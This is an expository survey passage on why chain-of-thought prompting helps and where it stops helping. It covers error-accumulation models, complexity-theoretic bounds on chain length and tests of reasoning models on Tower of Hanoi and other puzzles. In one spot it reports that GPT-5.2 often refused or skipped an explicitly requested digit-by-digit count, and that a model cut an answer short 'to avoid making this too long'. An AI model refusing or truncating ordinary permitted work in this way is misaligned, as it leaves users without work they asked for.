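Wu and colleagues sampled 60 solutions to each of 30 competition mathematics problems from each Qwen2.5 model they tested. The most accurate solution length fell from 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion weights to 4 steps for the one with 72 billion. For the largest model, solutions of the best length were as much as 40 points more accurate than the longest ones. Part of that gap probably arose because the researchers picked the best length after seeing the scores. A solution may also be long because the model was struggling, in which case shortening it wouldn't help.

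The same caution applies to *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), which compares several chains that the same reasoning model generated for the same question. On mathematics tests, the shortest chains were on average 2.2 to 15.7 points more accurate than randomly chosen ones, and the longest were 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate. However, *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that models solve a given question only when the chain exceeds a minimum number of tokens.

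### Limits on planning and on calculation

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought*, define a model's reasoning boundary as the greatest problem difficulty at which it still reaches a given accuracy. They divide problems into three zones by whether the model's accuracy is above 90%, between 10% and 90%, or below 10%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was above 90% on multiplications with products up to 220,000 and below 10% once products exceeded 2 million. When asked only to plan the solution to a word problem, it scored above 90% for plans of fewer than two steps and below 10% for plans of more than four.

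Accumulating errors alone don't easily explain the planning result. With a constant error rate per step, accuracy falls to 10% at about 22 times the length where it falls to 90% (ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 ≈ 22). Here the whole drop happened within a few steps, so longer plans must also have been harder in some other way.

When a task needs both calculation and planning, Chen and colleagues combine the two boundaries, B(c) and B(p), with a weighted harmonic mean:

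B = 1 / [N₁ / (B(c) − b₁) + N₂ / (B(p) − b₂)]

N₁, N₂, b₁ and b₂ are constants for the task. The smaller value counts most in a harmonic mean, so on harder problems the weaker skill sets the limit, and improving the stronger one helps little. If a calculator makes B(c) infinite, the boundary depends on planning alone. The measured boundaries closely follow the formula, but this is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because four constants can be adjusted to improve the fit.

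Their tests of prompts are more directly useful. On BigGSM, a set of word problems with larger numbers and longer solutions than GSM8K, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 57.0% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and 71.6% with a calculation tool. Without a tool, a prompt that limited the calculation in each step, and used as few steps as that limit allowed, raised the score to 64.4%. Increasing the number of steps in the prompt first raised accuracy and then lowered it, as the formula of Wu and colleagues would predict.

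Majority voting over several chains (self-consistency) helped mainly in the middle zone and did not help where accuracy was below 10%. So its gain should also rise and then fall as problems get harder. *RBF++* (2025) extends the framework to reasoning models and to tasks with images.

### Splitting one choice into several

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering a question as choosing among N possible answers. They argue that the error of a direct answer grows as a power of N:

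E_direct = c N^(2/d) D^(−1/d)

D is the amount of training data, d is roughly the number of independent ways in which inputs can vary, and c is a constant. A chain of thought replaces the single choice with n smaller ones, each among m options, so that N = m^n. Its error is at most the sum of the errors of the small choices:

E_CoT ≤ c D^(−1/d) × n × m^(2/d)

For small errors this is close to the p^n model, because 1 − p^n is then about n(1 − p). If d = 2 and c D^(−1/d) = 0.01, a direct choice among 64 answers has an error of 64%, while six two-way choices have a total error of at most 12%. Splitting the choice can also increase the error when there are few answers. With d = 4 and 16 possible answers, the error rises from 4% for a direct choice to as much as 5.7% for four two-way choices. This might explain why written steps sometimes lower accuracy on easy problems.

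The best number of options per step is e^(d/2), and the best number of steps is (2/d) ln N. Using more steps than that adds error. As N grows, the error of direct answers rises much faster than the error with written steps, so the gain from written steps increases until direct answers fail completely, after which it can only shrink. In the example with d = 2, direct answers fail completely at 100 possible answers, where the error with written steps is about 12.5%. At a trillion possible answers, the error with written steps is about 75%.

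Nadgir and colleagues used five prompts that asked for increasingly detailed solutions to test the prediction that solutions have a best length. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the fewest errors at intermediate lengths on GSM8K and on a set of competition problems. With DeepSeek-V3, the hardest group of problems showed no clear best length, and the researchers had chosen the groups to give the clearest signal. They acknowledge that these experiments don't prove that a best length exists. The longer prompts also asked for repeated checking, so solution length wasn't the only thing that changed.

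A more basic problem is that the theory assumes similar inputs mostly have the same answer, which is often untrue of algorithmic tasks. In a coin-flip problem, for example, one extra flip reverses the answer. These problems have only two possible answers, so under the theory they should gain nothing from being split into steps, yet written steps took LaMDA from guessing to near-perfect accuracy on two-person problems. When the researchers grouped pictures into random classes, which breaks the same assumption, error no longer followed their power law. The number of possible answers is therefore a poor measure of difficulty for many algorithmic problems.

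### Errors that fade and errors that grow

The effect of a wrong step depends on the task. In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) model a chain as a series of questions, each built from the earlier questions and answers. For example, a model could compute 7 × 26 in the steps 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. The researchers show that the expected error is at most the sum of two parts.

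One part is the error the model would make on the last question if every earlier answer were right. This is where written steps help, because they can turn an unfamiliar problem into a final question like those in the training data. The other part comes from the model's own mistakes, which lead it to a different last question, such as 150 + 42. This cost depends on two sensitivities: φ measures how much the model's answer changes when the question changes slightly, and δ measures how much the next question changes when earlier questions and answers do. For a chain of K questions, the bound on the cost is proportional to

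(1 − (φδ)^(K−1)) / (1 − φδ)

or to K − 1 when φδ = 1. With 20 questions, this factor is about 2 for φδ = 0.5, 19 for φδ = 1 and 155 for φδ = 1.2. So as problems get longer, the damage can level off, grow steadily or grow exponentially. (If φ is below 1 and δ above 1, a more complicated formula applies, and the damage can grow exponentially even when their product is below 1.)

In a running total, a mistake of 5 makes every later total wrong by 5, and each new mistake adds to it, so the error grows steadily. In the task of choosing numbers from a list, each step keeps the largest of three values, so a mistake in one of the smaller values often disappears. When errors grow exponentially, writing out the steps could be less accurate than answering directly, a result the basic model rules out.

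Zhang and colleagues prove that their bound is the best possible, but it describes the worst case. Predicting an actual model's accuracy would require estimates of φ and δ. The bound also limits the size of the error, while most tests of algorithmic tasks use exact match, so a total that is off by 5 scores zero whether or not the error would have grown.

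## Explanation from the number of written steps a problem needs

The formulas for accumulating errors take the number of steps as given. Complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory a problem requires grow with its size, helps explain why a problem needs that many steps. If larger problems need longer chains of thought, written steps will stop helping once the chain is too short for the problem, however accurate each step is.

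### Why written tokens add computation

Most language models are transformers, which compute the next token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers, 96 in the largest GPT-3 model. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from earlier positions in the text, for all positions at once. A longer prompt therefore adds calculations that run in parallel, but none that run one after another. In that model, a question about 500 towns goes through the same 96 layers as a question about 5.

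Suppose one road leads out of each town, and we want to know where a traveler ends up after k roads. If each layer of a 96-layer model follows one road, the model can answer directly only when k is at most 96. With written steps, the model can write the name of each town it reaches. Each new token passes through all the layers along with the text so far, so each pass starts from the result of the last one. Following one road per token is then enough for any k, as long as the steps fit in the context window.

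### Complexity classes

Theorists describe the limits of transformers by comparing them with circuits and simple computers. A complexity class is the set of problems that one kind of machine can solve at every input size. Each class in the table includes all the classes above it. The number of gates in the circuits can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

| Class | Machine | Example |
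|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuit with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates | Does a list contain a 1? |
| TC⁰ | The same, with gates that can also take a majority vote | Multiplying two long numbers |
| NC¹ | Circuit whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input size | Following five cups through a long series of swaps |
| L | Program with only enough memory for a few counters | Do two-way roads connect two towns? |
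| NL | The same, with the ability to make lucky guesses | Do one-way roads lead from one town to another? |
| P | Program whose running time grows as a fixed power of the input size | Shortest path |
| NP | Program that checks a proposed solution that quickly | Hamilton path |

Almost all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, as theorists generally believe, no such transformer can track the five cups correctly through shuffles of every length.

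That limit can explain only some of the failures in the prompting experiments. Coin flips, long addition, multiplication and sorting are all in TC⁰, so a fixed number of layers with majority gates can handle them at any size. GPT-4's failure to multiply four-digit numbers must have some other cause, such as what the model learned in training. The limit could explain failures on route problems, because connectivity and shortest path are probably outside TC⁰.

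### What chains of different lengths allow

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's power depends on t(n), the number of tokens it writes before answering an input of length n.

| Written steps | What transformers can solve | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some problems in TC⁰ | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n | Possibly slightly more | Nothing outside L, so not one-way connectivity if L ≠ NL |
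| About n | Anything a finite automaton can, including the five cups | Nothing that needs much more than n² time, or more than about n memory |
| About n² | One-way connectivity | Nothing that needs much more than n⁴ time |
| Any fixed power of n | Every problem in P | Nothing outside P |

A finite automaton reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of thought has around 10 steps if its length grows logarithmically with the input and around 1,000 if it grows linearly, up to a constant factor. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

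These rows follow from a general result about Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. If TIME(t) is the set of problems a Turing machine solves in about t steps, and CoT(t) the set that some transformer solves with about t written steps, then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

where the right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. The proof of the left half builds a transformer that writes one token for each step of the machine. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To work out the next step, attention adds up the earlier moves to locate the machine on its tape, then retrieves the last symbol written there.

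The construction assumes an idealized model. Attention is spread equally over a chosen set of tokens and is zero elsewhere, a position can't attend to itself, and a standard rescaling operation inside each layer can be applied to selected parts of the data. The numbers inside the model also need slightly more digits as the text gets longer. The upper limits in the table hold without the first three assumptions, so they are more robust than the construction.

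*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) covers transformers whose internal numbers have a fixed number of bits. Without written steps, these transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, which excludes multiplication and tracking which side of a coin is up after a series of flips. With T written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can, with each step writing roughly the output of one gate. In experiments, written steps greatly raised accuracy on problems that are hard to parallelize, such as combining a long series of rearrangements or repeatedly squaring a number. The improvement was largest for models with few layers.

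Those results are about circuits and abstract machines, but Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied solutions like those a student might write. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, they proved that a constant-size transformer can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations by writing out the derivation in ordinary mathematical notation. They also covered dynamic programming, the method behind Dziri and colleagues' task of choosing numbers from a list.

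The content of the tokens matters as well as their number. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that replacing the chain with filler or a restatement of the question lowers accuracy to the limit for direct answers. The useful tokens must also build on one another, over a number of steps that grows with the input. As predicted, small transformers trained on sequences of rearrangements were perfectly accurate at every length when they had a chain and did no better than guessing when the researchers erased it. This fits the 2022 test in which a row of dots did not improve LaMDA's performance on word problems.

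### An example with 10 and 30 towns

Algorithms textbooks usually count steps for a computer that can read any part of its memory directly, whereas a Turing machine has to move along its tape. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that transformers can imitate the textbook kind of computer too, with chains longer only by a factor that grows as a power of a logarithm. For chains made of ordinary tokens, their proof lets the model get slightly wider as the input grows. The number of operations in an algorithm is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the chain length needed to write out its steps.

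Take the problem of finding the shortest distance between every pair of towns. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm starts with a table of direct distances and then considers each town k as a possible stopover. For every pair i and j, it applies the update

distance(i, j) = the smaller of distance(i, j) and distance(i, k) + distance(k, j)

If the roads A–B, B–C and A–C are 2 km, 1 km and 5 km long, going through B shortens the distance from A to C from 5 km to 2 + 1 = 3 km. Each of i, j and k can take n values, so there are n³ updates.

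| Towns | Updates | Tokens at 20 per update | All steps right at 99.9% per update | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 30 | 27,000 | 540,000 | Almost 0% | 7% |

Tripling the number of towns makes the chain 27 times as long. Under the p^n model, a per-step accuracy that is good enough for 10 towns can be far too low for 30. If roads are two-way, a program can skip the trivial and duplicate updates, which leaves 360 updates for 10 towns and 12,180 for 30, but the count grows just as steeply.

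The worked examples in prompts from 2022 to 2024 were tiny by comparison, often with only two or three words or blocks. A model that had seen a handful of steps would have to continue the pattern for hundreds or thousands of steps. GPT-3 also had a window of only 2,048 tokens, which would have held about 100 updates.

However, an algorithm's step count is only an upper limit on what the problem needs. Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, gave an algorithm that takes on the order of n^2.9995 steps when the distances are whole numbers of moderate size. This refuted a long-standing conjecture that no algorithm could beat n³ by even a small power of n, so the cubic count isn't a lower bound. At 30 towns the new algorithm would save about 46 of the 27,000 updates if constant factors were the same, which makes no practical difference here.

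The number of written steps depends heavily on whether the model must find one route or list every path. The NLGraph task requires only the shortest route, which a simple version of Dijkstra's algorithm finds in about n² operations, or 100 for 10 towns and 900 for 30. NLGraph's prompt listed every path, which makes the chain much longer than necessary.

### Lower bounds on the length of a chain

To prove that a short chain can't solve a problem, theorists have to rule out every possible short chain, including ones that use an algorithm nobody has thought of. Ordinary lower bounds on running time hardly help. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, note that if one pass through a transformer takes about n² time, a proof that a problem needs time T(n) implies a chain of at least about T(n)/n² tokens. For most specific problems in P, the best proven bound on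 running time is only about n, so dividing it by n² gives no useful bound on chain length.

One way around this is to study a more restricted transformer. In a 2025 paper that Tomlinson and colleagues summarize, Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues assumed that each attention head reads exactly one earlier token at a time. They proved that such a transformer needs a chain at least proportional to n for parity (the coin-flip problem), multiplication and finding the median of a list. For reachability in a graph with one-way links and no loops, it needs on the order of E log V steps, where E is the number of links and V the number of nodes. For each problem, they also gave a procedure whose number of steps is within a logarithmic factor of the bound.

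Tomlinson and colleagues instead limited how much information can reach the end of the text in one pass. Their bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) model draws a line anywhere through the input. Information from before the line can cross it in two ways:

- a summary of at most a bits, prepared without knowing what comes after the line
- at most b individual tokens, chosen with knowledge of what comes after the line

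Everything else in the model can be arbitrarily powerful. A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed a and b are enough for inputs of every size, wherever the line falls. Otherwise, it is BAPO-hard.

Parity is easy, because a single bit can record whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Majority, the problem of deciding whether a list has more 1s than 0s, is hard. If the line comes after 60 digits, the remaining digits could still put either 1s or 0s in the majority, so the summary has to include the exact number of 1s. That takes 6 bits, and longer lists need more. Looking up a few individual digits doesn't help much.

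A chain of thought can break a hard problem into easy steps, one per token. To find out how many steps are necessary, Tomlinson and colleagues constructed sets of inputs whose first parts differ in ways the model can't detect. If there are more than 2^a possible first parts, two must produce the same a-bit summary. The researchers also add decoy tokens that use up the b lookups, and they keep the two inputs indistinguishable at every step of a short chain. The model then writes the same chain and gives the same answer for both, although the right answers differ.

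| Task | Shortest possible chain | Best known chain |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of n digits | At least proportional to n | About n log n |
| Match3: do two earlier numbers and the last one add up to a multiple of m? | At least proportional to n | About n |
| Reachability with n nodes and m links | At least proportional to m | About n² |
| Following a chain of k pointers | Not given | k |

In the original BAPO model, chains of about n tokens could solve any problem, even ones that no computer can solve, because once the model had copied the input, one side of the line always contained a complete copy. For the right-hand column, Tomlinson and colleagues therefore required the summary itself to be computable under the same limits. The bounds in the middle column hold with or without this restriction.

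These results depend on how well the idealized model matches a real one. The idealized models disagree about parity, which needs a long chain in Bavandpour and colleagues' model but none in the BAPO model. GPT-4-Turbo scored close to guessing on coin flips when it wrote no steps. This fits Bavandpour and colleagues' model better, but doesn't establish that the steps were mathematically necessary. The assumption of a fixed bandwidth is also hard to apply to short inputs, because counting to 100 takes only 7 bits and a large transformer can store them in thousands of numbers at each position.

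### Tests of the BAPO predictions

Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on majority, Match3 and reachability, with sizes from 5 to 101. The reachability graphs had at most three times as many edges as nodes. At each size, the models answered 250 questions where the answer was yes and 250 where it was no, so guessing would score 50%.

When its internal reasoning was off and the prompt didn't ask for written steps, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect at every setting, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and Match3 at size 101, but its accuracy on majority fell to about 75%. On BAPO-easy tasks such as finding the largest number in a list, the models could be almost perfect without reasoning, and when they did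 reason, they didn't use more tokens on longer lists.

The researchers then kept GPT-5.2's internal reasoning off and prompted it to write out its steps instead. This test is their closest to ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

| Prompt (GPT-5.2, internal reasoning off) | Match3 and reachability | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | High accuracy; length grows roughly in proportion to size | Poor |
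| The steps of a suitable algorithm | High accuracy; length grows roughly in proportion to size | Poor |
| Exactly 50 or 100 words | Better than no steps, but worse as problems grow | Poor |
| Exactly 200 words | Nearly perfect even at size 101 | Poor |

On Match3 and reachability, the gain from unrestricted written steps grew toward 50 points, the maximum possible above guessing. With a limit of 50 or 100 words, accuracy fell as the problems grew. A length limit can therefore shrink the gain from prompting even when the same model could stay accurate by writing more. Length limits probably affected some earlier experiments, such as the addition tests in which code-davinci-002 ran out of context window beyond 19 digits.

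A graph with 101 nodes could have up to 303 links, so the 200-word result could amount to less than one word per link. This is consistent with a bound proportional to m, because the bound doesn't specify the constant and the proof concerns the hardest graphs. For the same reasons, we can't use the bound to calculate the size at which a particular prompt will fail.

Naming the algorithm made little difference on these two tasks. When told only to think step by step, GPT-5.2 often chose the proof's linear procedure for Match3, and it searched the graph on the reachability task. By 2026, a leading model no longer needed a prompt to explain such procedures, but the prompt still had to allow enough written steps to carry them out.

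### Hamilton path, P versus NP and the refuted hypothesis

Hamilton path is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers whose chains grow polynomially with n can solve exactly the problems in P. Some transformer can therefore solve every Hamilton path problem with such chains if and only if P = NP.

Nobody has settled which is true. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a late-November blog post about a run of proofs by AI systems, Aaronson (2026) expected a proof of P ≠ NP before long. Even such a proof would show only that the length of the necessary chains eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, not how long they must be for 20 towns.

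Theorists used to get stronger statements from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis implied that many other NP-complete problems take exponential time too, and one could have argued from it that Hamilton path needs exponentially long chains of thought.

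That argument no longer works, because OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations of the hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI's algorithm, as described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), solves 3-SAT in time

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

multiplied by a fixed power of the input size. The exponent grows more slowly than any cn, though only just. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation a month later.

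The refutation doesn't make Hamilton path easy either. As Computational Complexity explains, translating problems such as Traveling Salesman into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new algorithm to help. The best algorithms for Traveling Salesman, which can also find Hamilton paths, still take roughly 2^n time. Theorists may instead adopt a weaker hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) suggests assuming that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(n^c) time for some c between 0 and 1, but after October 2026 it would be unwise to build much on a new conjecture of this kind.

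We can still calculate how long a chain a known method would need. A standard method uses a table to record, for every set of towns and every possible last town in it, whether some route visits exactly those towns and ends there. For n towns, the table has n × 2^(n−1) entries, which is 5,120 for 10 towns and about 10.5 million for 20. A model could write out the whole table within a modern context window for 10 towns, but not for 20. These counts apply only to this method, and on most graphs a search that abandons dead ends would finish much sooner.

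### Why the theory explains little about small graphs

Results about TC⁰, P and NP cannot rule out a direct answer at a fixed problem size, because they describe what happens as problems grow without limit. NLGraph's easy problems have at most about 10 nodes, and there are 2^45, or about 35 trillion, ways to draw links among 10 labeled nodes. Because that number is finite, a circuit with a fixed number of layers could in principle store the right answer to a yes-or-no question about every such graph.

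Depth isn't a serious obstacle at that size either, so GPT-3-era models didn't fail on small graphs because they ran out of layers. In the example with one road out of each town, the first layer can find the town two roads ahead of each town, the next can join these two-road stretches into stretches of four, and so on. In the best case, four layers cover 16 roads, more than enough for 10 towns.

The bounds also concern the hardest input of each size, whereas experiments mostly use random inputs, such as NLGraph's connectivity graphs, which have very short routes. NP-completeness cannot explain why solved examples lowered accuracy on NLGraph's easy Hamilton path problems, since the problems were the same with and without the examples.

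### What a prompt can get out of a fixed model

A theorem that transformers can solve a problem shows that suitable weights exist. Those weights could differ from problem to problem, and training may never find them, as with the small models that failed to learn four-digit multiplication. Prompting is even more limited because it doesn't change the weights.

*Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that prompting is Turing-complete, which means that a single transformer with fixed size and weights can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The number of written steps is close to what a transformer built specially for the problem would need. So keeping the weights fixed does not, in principle, prevent prompting from working on problems of any size.

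But the researchers designed the transformer in the proof to execute instructions, and its prompt is in effect a computer program. GPT-4 got its weights from predicting text, and its users write a few worked examples or "Let's think step by step." The theorem doesn't show that there is a prompt that would make GPT-4 stack 20 blocks reliably, or that a worked example is a good way to specify a program. It also assumes the model can write as many tokens as the computation takes, while actual models have a limited context window and sometimes stop early.

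GPT-5.2's results on majority show that a model may not follow a procedure it seems able to carry out. The procedure requires no search or planning, only adding one for each 1 in the list. With internal reasoning on, the model was nearly perfect, and its token use suggests that it was counting digit by digit. With internal reasoning off, Tomlinson and colleagues explicitly told it to count that way, but it often refused or went straight to a wrong total. They suggest that clearer guidance on how to split up a problem, or training on solutions that do this, could help where a model tends to take a shortcut.

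## 2025 to 2026: models trained to reason, on larger puzzles and graphs

Reasoning models write at length, so researchers can use them to test whether more written reasoning keeps helping as problems grow. In the best-known test, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, June 2025), accuracy fell to zero on large puzzles even when the prompt contained the algorithm. Critics replied that the experiments themselves caused much of the failure.

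### Four puzzles

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never a larger disk onto a smaller one | 2^n − 1, so 31 for 5 disks and 1,023 for 10 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, without moving backward | (n + 1)² − 1, so 24 for n = 4 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
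| Blocks World | Combine two stacks of blocks into one, alternating between them | Roughly proportional to n |

Shojaee and colleagues compared pairs of models that share a base but differ in whether they reason at length: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and used a program to replay every move.

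On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both scored zero on large ones. The gain from long reasoning therefore starts near zero or below it, rises, and falls back to zero. The model of accumulating errors predicts the rise and fall, but not a loss on small puzzles. The researchers link that loss to overthinking, since the reasoning models often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones.

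The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles got larger, then fewer near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they were mostly far below their token limit. OpenAI's o3-mini showed the largest drop.

### The algorithm in the prompt

In the test most relevant to prompting, Shojaee and colleagues added an algorithm to the prompt. For Tower of Hanoi, they gave the standard recursive algorithm, which moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. Accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The researchers found this surprising because carrying out a given procedure should take much less work than finding one.

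The result is less surprising if the models already knew the procedure. Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, and a prompt that repeats what a model learned in training adds little. Shojaee and colleagues addressed this objection by repeating the test on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again found no meaningful improvement. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a backtracking search, which tries every move for every checker, calls itself on the result, and backs up from dead ends. It doesn't identify the correct move in advance, so a model that followed it faithfully would have to write far more than the solution itself. The Checker Jumping test therefore can't show that models fail to execute a procedure that requires no search.

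Unlike the 2022 addition prompts of Zhou, Nova and colleagues, the Tower of Hanoi prompt stated the procedure in general terms, without working through an example with actual disks. The recursive algorithm also demands more memory, since the model has to track which of up to n unfinished calls it is in. *A model of errors in transformers*, published in 2026, uses a prompt with a rule that requires less memory. The model writes the move number in binary, and the position of the rightmost 1 gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. This kind of rule would make a better test of execution, because each move depends only on its number and the disk's current peg.

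The Tower of Hanoi result does show that the models failed even though they knew the procedure. In the running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues, models likewise failed at long tasks although the prompt gave them the plan.

### Slips and collapse

A sudden collapse doesn't by itself mean that a model has stopped following the procedure. If errors accumulate at a constant rate, with accuracy p on each move, the chance of solving n disks is

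A(n) = p^(2^n − 1)

and since one more disk doubles the number of moves and adds one,

A(n + 1) = p × A(n)²

So each extra disk roughly squares the success rate. With p = 0.995:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

These numbers fall sharply as the number of disks increases, even though nothing about the model changes. DeepSeek-R1's results show a similar drop. It solved 18.2% of 8-disk puzzles and essentially none with 9 disks, where the formula predicts about 3%, or less than one success in 25 attempts on average.

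Claude's results don't fit a constant error rate per move. With thinking on, Claude was nearly perfect at five disks. Even if its accuracy there was only 95%, a constant error rate would give it 66% at eight disks, but its actual accuracy was close to zero. It also failed before move 50 with 12 disks, but got through more than 100 moves with 10. The shortest 12-disk solution begins with the entire 1,023-move solution for 10 disks, so Claude was making mistakes on moves it could get right in the smaller puzzle. Something about the larger puzzle made the early steps less reliable. Anil and colleagues saw the same effect in 2022 in models fine-tuned on parity.

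Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 with greedy decoding to find out whether random sampling caused the failures. The model did slightly worse, collapsing at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out bad luck in sampling but not accumulating errors, because a model can also make mistakes under greedy decoding.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen credited most of the writing to Claude Opus and later called the reply a joke, but its main objections still deserve an answer.

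The solutions to the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles could not fit into an answer. A 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves. At about 10 tokens per move, it would take roughly 328,000 tokens, five times the limit of 64,000. By Lawsen's estimate, that limit allows for 12 or 13 disks at most, and the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* accordingly leaves out everything above 12. But an 8-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before they reached the limit. He suggests that they stopped early to limit the length of their answers, and cites one in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may well explain some short answers, but it doesn't explain the illegal moves, the first of which typically came around move 40 or 50 in the 8-disk puzzles.

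Another objection is that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the original experiment counted those puzzles as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped them. Their finding still holds in a weaker form, because the models they tested mostly failed from three pairs on, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and they often went wrong by the fourth move.

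Lawsen also points out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the smallest number of moves, although the checking program accepted any valid solution. Finding a nearly shortest solution takes little computation, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, so the prompt may have led the models to attempt a much harder problem than the one they were graded on.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the River Crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of pairs is evidently a poor measure of difficulty here. With a boat for four, two pairs can repeatedly cross and one pair can bring the boat back. Every actor stays with their own agent, so no crossing can break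 the rules, and 100 pairs take 2 × 100 − 3 = 197 crossings. With a boat for three, five pairs is the largest solvable case, and few sequences of crossings work, so a solver has to search for one. The model found a long, repetitive solution easier than a short one that required search.

### Splitting Tower of Hanoi into stages

Tower of Hanoi is also repetitive, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on it. To rule out the output limit as a cause, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the puzzle into stages. In each prompt, they gave the model the current position and asked for only the next few moves. They ran the puzzle 10 times at each size from 3 to 10 disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. They concluded that the difficulty lies in the puzzle's structure rather than in the length of the answer.

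The experiment weakens the output-limit explanation, but it doesn't show whether failures come from the puzzle's structure or from accumulated errors. An 8-disk puzzle still takes 255 moves, and one wrong move in any stage spoils the solution. Starting from the middle may even make the puzzle harder, because the model has to work out from the position how far the procedure has progressed.

Another version, in which two copies of the model took turns, did worse and began to fail at four disks. The copies usually made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing, so they failed more because they lost the overall plan than because they made slips.

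A system that corrects mistakes at every move can go much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that completed the 20-disk puzzle, which has 1,048,575 moves. To have even a 50% chance of that without correction, a model could make only about one mistake in 1.5 million moves. The system instead asks for each move separately, discards answers that show signs of trouble, and keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of the others. If a single sample is right with probability p, the samples are independent, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the vote is right with probability

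1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the chance of getting each move wrong is about one in a million, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle. A lead of four votes raises the chance of finishing to 99%. Self-consistency, which votes on whole solutions, would fail at this size because no sampled solution would be right.

This result fits the view that the models struggled with Tower of Hanoi because they were unreliable. But voting works only if the right move is the most common answer at every position. The system's designers, not the model, divided the task into single moves, so the result should not be credited to a prompt.

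### Puzzles in 2026

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on nine puzzles at five or more levels of difficulty, with zero-shot prompts that stayed the same at every level. On Tower of Hanoi, all six models solved the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the fourth. GPT-5 Pro was among those that failed there. On Boolean satisfiability, the general form of 3-SAT, GPT-5 Pro solved every level up to the sixth, while most other models failed from the third level on.

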